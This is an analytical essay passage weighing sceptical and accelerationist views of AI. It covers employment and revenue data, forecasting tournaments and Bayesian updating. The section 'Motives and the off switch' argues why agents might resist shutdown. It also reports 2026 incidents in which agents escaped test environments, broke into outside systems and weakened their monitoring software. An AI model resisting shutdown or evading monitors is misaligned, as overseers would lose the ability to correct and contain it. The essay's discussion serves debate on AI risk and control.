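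At the start of 2026, AI's measured effects on employment and productivity were small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% of American firms told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had increased their staff, and 2.0% that it had reduced it. The combined share was slightly lower than two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. The Census figures count firms rather than jobs, so big cuts at a few large employers would barely show. Both surveys predate most of the year's advances.

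Revenue fits the theory less well. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They think both companies are growing at least as fast as any company of their size ever has. People don't pay for a tool merely because it is available, so this growth reflects more than deployment. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026), up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026).

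However, $105 billion is only about a thousandth of the world economy. You and Bye note that if it tripled every year, it would match the whole economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. Growth may already be slowing. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, seven times its level at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) implies growth of 25% over the next three months, or about 2.4-fold a year. That is still extraordinary growth, and one quarter is too short a period to establish a trend.

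The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that most firms change slowly. It doesn't show that change will take decades, because revenue suggests that a minority of customers are moving very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

Their theory also fits uses that need permission better than uses that don't. A hospital has to approve a new system, but a hacker doesn't need the victim's approval. Persuasion is an important case in between. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human intelligence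 is special because of people's mastery of tools, not their biology, and that those tools include AI, so forecasters can improve as AI does. Even if both predictions hold, an AI could seek help by paying people or giving them good advice, without persuading them to act against their interests.

### Motives and the off switch

A common objection to the claim that AI might seek power is that programs don't want anything. *Persuasion*, for example, rejects the idea that AI systems will "grow their own goals". But a system can pursue a goal without desires, as a chess program plays to win without caring about winning. A person who wants power could also give a system that goal.

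Chess programs also illustrate why goals and intelligence might be independent. If a programmer reverses the scoring rule, the same search finds the moves that lose fastest. Critics can answer that this shows only what is possible. Language models learn from human writing and human ratings, so their goals are unlikely to be arbitrary and may end up close to ours. This is a good reason to doubt that nearly all superintelligences would be hostile, but if a system is very powerful, a small mismatch between its goals and ours could still matter a great deal.

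The argument that an AI agent would resist shutdown rests partly on counting outcomes. Suppose an agent's work can end in ten ways, nine of which require it to keep running. A goal chosen at random would favour one of those nine 90% of the time, giving the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Money and computing power are also useful for most goals. Critics point out that developers don't choose goals at random. Developers can reward an agent for accepting shutdown, or give it a job that ends the same day so that it gains nothing by running longer. The argument is therefore weak for short, limited tasks and stronger for an agent asked to run a business for a year.

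During 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments, broken into outside systems and sometimes weakened the software monitoring them. The agents may just have been too persistent at their tasks, but that would fit the argument that resistance will arise as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, even without a wish to survive. Some of the incidents happened during testing, which also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

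Turning off a program is easy when somebody notices the problem, has the authority to act and can manage without the program. These conditions become harder to meet as people rely more on AI. A hospital that used AI to run its wards couldn't switch it off as easily as a student can close a chatbot, and a developer can't switch off a copy running on someone else's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor believe people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and they say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Limits on access and human approval for risky actions would help, but the incidents suggest that control is harder than they thought, because companies with strong reasons to contain their own agents sometimes failed.

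### Which limits last

| Limit | Effect on the speed of change | Effect on the final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and construction | Large, often years for each round | Small, because the work eventually gets done |
| Laws, habits and organisations | Large, and decades in some past cases | Lasting only if people keep the ability to refuse |
| Private knowledge | Moderate | Small if firms connect AI to their records |
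| Chaos | Small | Permanent, but it affects everyone's plans |
| Computational hardness | Small for most practical problems | Permanent for tasks such as guessing a strong key |
| Rivals with similar AI | Uncertain, since competition can also speed things up | Affects which AI or owner has power, more than whether people do |

The permanent limits would stop a superintelligence from being all-powerful, but they wouldn't keep people in charge, because people face them too. Only the ability to refuse keeps people in charge directly, and they could gradually give it up without any machine taking it from them. The slower limits still help because they make a sudden takeover through secret inventions much less likely and give people time to notice problems, though less time for attacks that need only computers.

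Company records could show how fast organisations are adapting to AI. If firms that use AI report productivity gains of 10% by early 2029, instead of the 1.4% that executives expected, organisations will be adapting far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predict. A company could also test its control over AI agents by halting all those in one department without warning and recording how long the shutdown took, whether any agent kept running and how much work stopped. If the drill became too expensive for managers to allow every year, the off switch would no longer offer much protection.

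## What the record of forecasts shows

Most predictions that the world was about to change completely have been wrong, so a new one needs unusually strong evidence. A sceptic can doubt that superintelligence is near for this reason alone, without having an opinion about chips, training data or hospitals. Critics add that nobody can test the superintelligence prediction, because an intelligence explosion would happen only once and the years before it might look ordinary.

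In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would turn into "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Adams began with how quickly coal extraction doubled and extended the pattern to thought. The population model that Thorstad cites, which predicted an infinite population in 2026, failed in much the same way.

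The complaint about testing fits some believers well. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people could be more certain that a technological singularity would come than about how it would happen. Ray Kurzweil holds that each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. If progress stalls, Kurzweil can reply that the next technology hasn't arrived yet, which makes the theory very hard to refute. Fisher and Severini contrast this with Bostrom's more modest view that superintelligence is likely if it is feasible and current trends continue. Forecasts with dates and numbers are easier to prove wrong, and some of those dates have passed.

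### What to compare AI with

How sceptical to be at the start depends on the reference class, which is the group of past cases that a person treats as similar. A simple rule, due to Laplace, turns a track record into a probability:

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

Forecasts of superintelligence depend on what people compare it with, and no rule determines which comparison is right. If it belongs with 50 failed predictions of imminent transformation, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a chance of 1 in 52, or about 2%. A comparison with electricity suggests a large change that takes decades. People who compare it with earlier AI milestones will notice that models have passed many of them, often earlier than forecast.

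Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute is mostly about history rather than technology. People disagree about how technology usually progresses and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. That was a fair description when they wrote in January 2025, but it is less complete now that researchers can measure how much AI contributes to its own development.

### How far correct predictions should move a sceptic

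Suppose a sceptic gives the believers' view a 1% chance of being right. The believers then make several predictions, each with a 60% chance of coming true if they are right and a 20% chance if they are wrong, so each success triples the odds in their favour.

| Correct predictions so far | Sceptic's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

On the same numbers, each wrong prediction halves the odds, so five correct predictions and two wrong ones would leave the sceptic with a probability of 38%.

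The example assumes that the predictions are independent. If five benchmark scores all rose because of one improvement in training, a sceptic learns little more from them than from one score. The example also assumes that the two sides really expected different results, which often isn't true.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known test began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament with 169 participants, including experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. This table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

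| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The Olympiad result came in July 2025. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view by a factor of about 65. But they all reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so the true factor is probably much closer to 3.

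Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So a habit of optimism about technology would have improved forecasts about AI but worsened others, such as this one. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple program that extended existing trends.

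The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust. But it found practically no correlation between how well people did on these questions and how much risk they saw from AI or anything else by 2100.

### Later forecasts

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after ChatGPT. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that reading their "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well.

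The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

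Todd blames part of the general error on hedging. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Ajeya Cotra also hedged in her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon. She wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post about the mistake in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours and that she raised her estimate a little in case the faster trend continued.

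Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks, each of which would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. She had previously given only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. Expecting a fast trend to slow down, in line with the objection from priors, is usually sensible, but here it made the forecasts worse.

People who expected rapid progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

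| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

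Cotra came third in this survey. In Planned Obsolescence, she looked back at her forecasts and found them somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner. Epoch AI explains that Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, for example, have expected similar benchmark scores but disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive, because Erdil put less weight on the scores as evidence of how well AI can do real work. Predicting next year's score correctly is therefore weak evidence for either person's AGI date.

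### What believers got wrong

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of AI development up to 2026, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo deserves credit for this because he wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT. But the scenario's success is hard to convert into odds, because a story doesn't give a probability for each event and readers can choose which details to check. The scenario also ends before the period in which Kokotajlo expected AGI, so its success gives little evidence about an intelligence explosion.

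Believers have made many errors too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five predictions it had settled by September. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site covers the loudest claims, so they aren't a fair sample of what believers expect. Amodei also seems to have been wrong more about the timing than the direction, since AI now writes most of Anthropic's code.

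*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as undecided. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

The same mixture appears in Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most. Progress on time horizons matched their model's actual prediction but was only two-thirds as fast as the line they published, because the chart contained an error. They first estimated that overall progress was at 65%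 of the predicted pace, then raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70–90%. The forecasters graded themselves, but they published the predictions in enough detail for others to check.

### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past estimates by the project's members. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to exist. The November row gives a probability instead of a median because the forecasters stated their new view that way.

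| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their median estimates were later, so the scenario is not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027.

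Sceptics joke that AGI is always five years away, and for a while that was true of Kokotajlo's estimates. His median was between four and five years away in December 2022 and still nearly five years away in January 2026. He had moved the date later partly because progress was slower in 2025. In April the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than it expected.

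The November change was much larger. In August, Lifland and colleagues still disagreed widely about when a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Three months later, they all expected AI to reach a more demanding milestone, replacing the best human researchers, in 2027. The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic.

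Lifland and colleagues admit that this study surprised them. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's figures had less than a 4% chance. They looked for a flaw in the model but reached no firm conclusion. A result that unlikely could also mean that the measurement is too high, and a forecast that moves by years because of one report could move back after another.

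A forecaster who never revised an estimate during these years would have been ignoring the evidence. But the revisions show that nobody should plan around a particular year, and that the intervals the forecasters gave in August were a better guide to the uncertainty than any median.

### Twenty-two people look for a crux

An early test that both sides accepted would make the argument much easier to settle. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find one. Everyone in the concerned group was an expert in a relevant subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

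Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians had begun to take notice of AI, not because of anything the sceptics said. Koçak and colleagues also cite the project as an intensive effort that produced little convergence.

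Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also didn't find a short-term question that would settle much of their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%, on average over the possible answers.

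The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to predict anything.

The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including great unhappiness or a large fall in population. The median answer was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed and how bad the worst outcome would be.

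This project is the best support for the objection that these arguments can't be tested. Two careful groups looked for a test that could be settled by 2030 and found only weak ones. But they were asking about catastrophe by 2100, which depends on AI's goals and how governments respond as well as on what AI can do. Claims about the pace of AI research are easier to test. The participants also worked in the weeks after GPT-4 came out, when there was far less evidence about that pace than there is now.

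### What would once have counted as alarming

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said there would be warning signs before a superintelligence emerged from a hacker's basement. People would first see AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, and then AI solving major mathematical problems, perhaps even a Millennium Problem, and that would be the time to panic.

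All of this had happened in some form by September 2026, when Aaronson wrote. He objects to the "shell game" in which people say that nobody ever doubted AI could do the latest thing, then name something else that would really change their minds. He says he was among those who were wrong about how important AI would become, and that Yudkowsky was right.

Anyone can avoid learning from evidence by changing their mind, after the event, about how likely it was under each hypothesis. A sceptic in 2006 might have thought AI was far more likely to solve a Millennium Problem if superintelligence was near. If the sceptic decides after such a result that it was equally likely either way, they never have to change their estimate of how near superintelligence is.

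Some tests, though, really were bad. People once took chess as a sign of general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that a machine could win without it. Marcus makes a reasonable argument of this kind when he points out that mathematics has proof checkers and most work doesn't. It would be more persuasive if he had used it beforehand to predict that AI would solve famous problems and stay weak elsewhere. Instead, he dismissed Schmidt's forecast, and that mistake should count against his wider account of what AI can't do.

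Aaronson's own test is also limited, because it relies on his memory of what people said and because the warning signs were reasons to start worrying but didn't prove what would come next. He grants that belief in AI doom resembles an apocalyptic religion, but argues that people now have to believe only the front-page news. That news does include solved problems and escaped agents, but the claim that AI will go on to improve itself faster and faster is still an extrapolation. The sceptics of 2006 would therefore have good reason to be alarmed, but not yet to accept the whole theory.

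### Accuracy about capabilities and claims about explosions

The earlier example, in which five correct predictions took a sceptic from 1% to 71%, compared only two views. A third view is that AI will progress quickly without an explosion. Suppose the sceptic gives that view 19% and slow progress 80%, leaving 1% for an explosion. Each capability prediction has a 60% chance of coming true under either fast view and a 20% chance under slow progress.

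| View | Before | After five correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion within years | 1% | 5% |
| Fast progress without an explosion | 19% | 93% |
| Slow progress | 80% | 2% |

The sceptic now has to stop expecting slow progress but has hardly any more reason to expect an explosion. More successes of the same kind would support the two fast views equally, so in this example they can never raise the chance of an explosion above 5%.

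Most of the forecasting record consists of results like Olympiad medals and benchmark scores, which count heavily against people who expected AI to stall but don't help decide between Kokotajlo and Narayanan and Kapoor. The record on wider effects is more favourable to the sceptics. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue is the main exception, because it grew faster than nearly everyone predicted. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. These sales show that customers value AI, but they don't show that AI can achieve its goals against opposition.

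A prediction on which the two fast views disagree would be a much better test. Suppose an explosion would give a 50% chance that the pace of AI progress doubles again within a year without extra chips or staff, while the other two views give it 5%. If the pace did double, the sceptic's estimate of the chance of an explosion would rise from 5% to about 34%, a bigger change than all five capability predictions produced together. METR's finding at Anthropic is the closest to this kind of evidence so far. It isn't a successful forecast by the AI Futures Project, though, because the project's own model had given such a large speed-up a very low probability.
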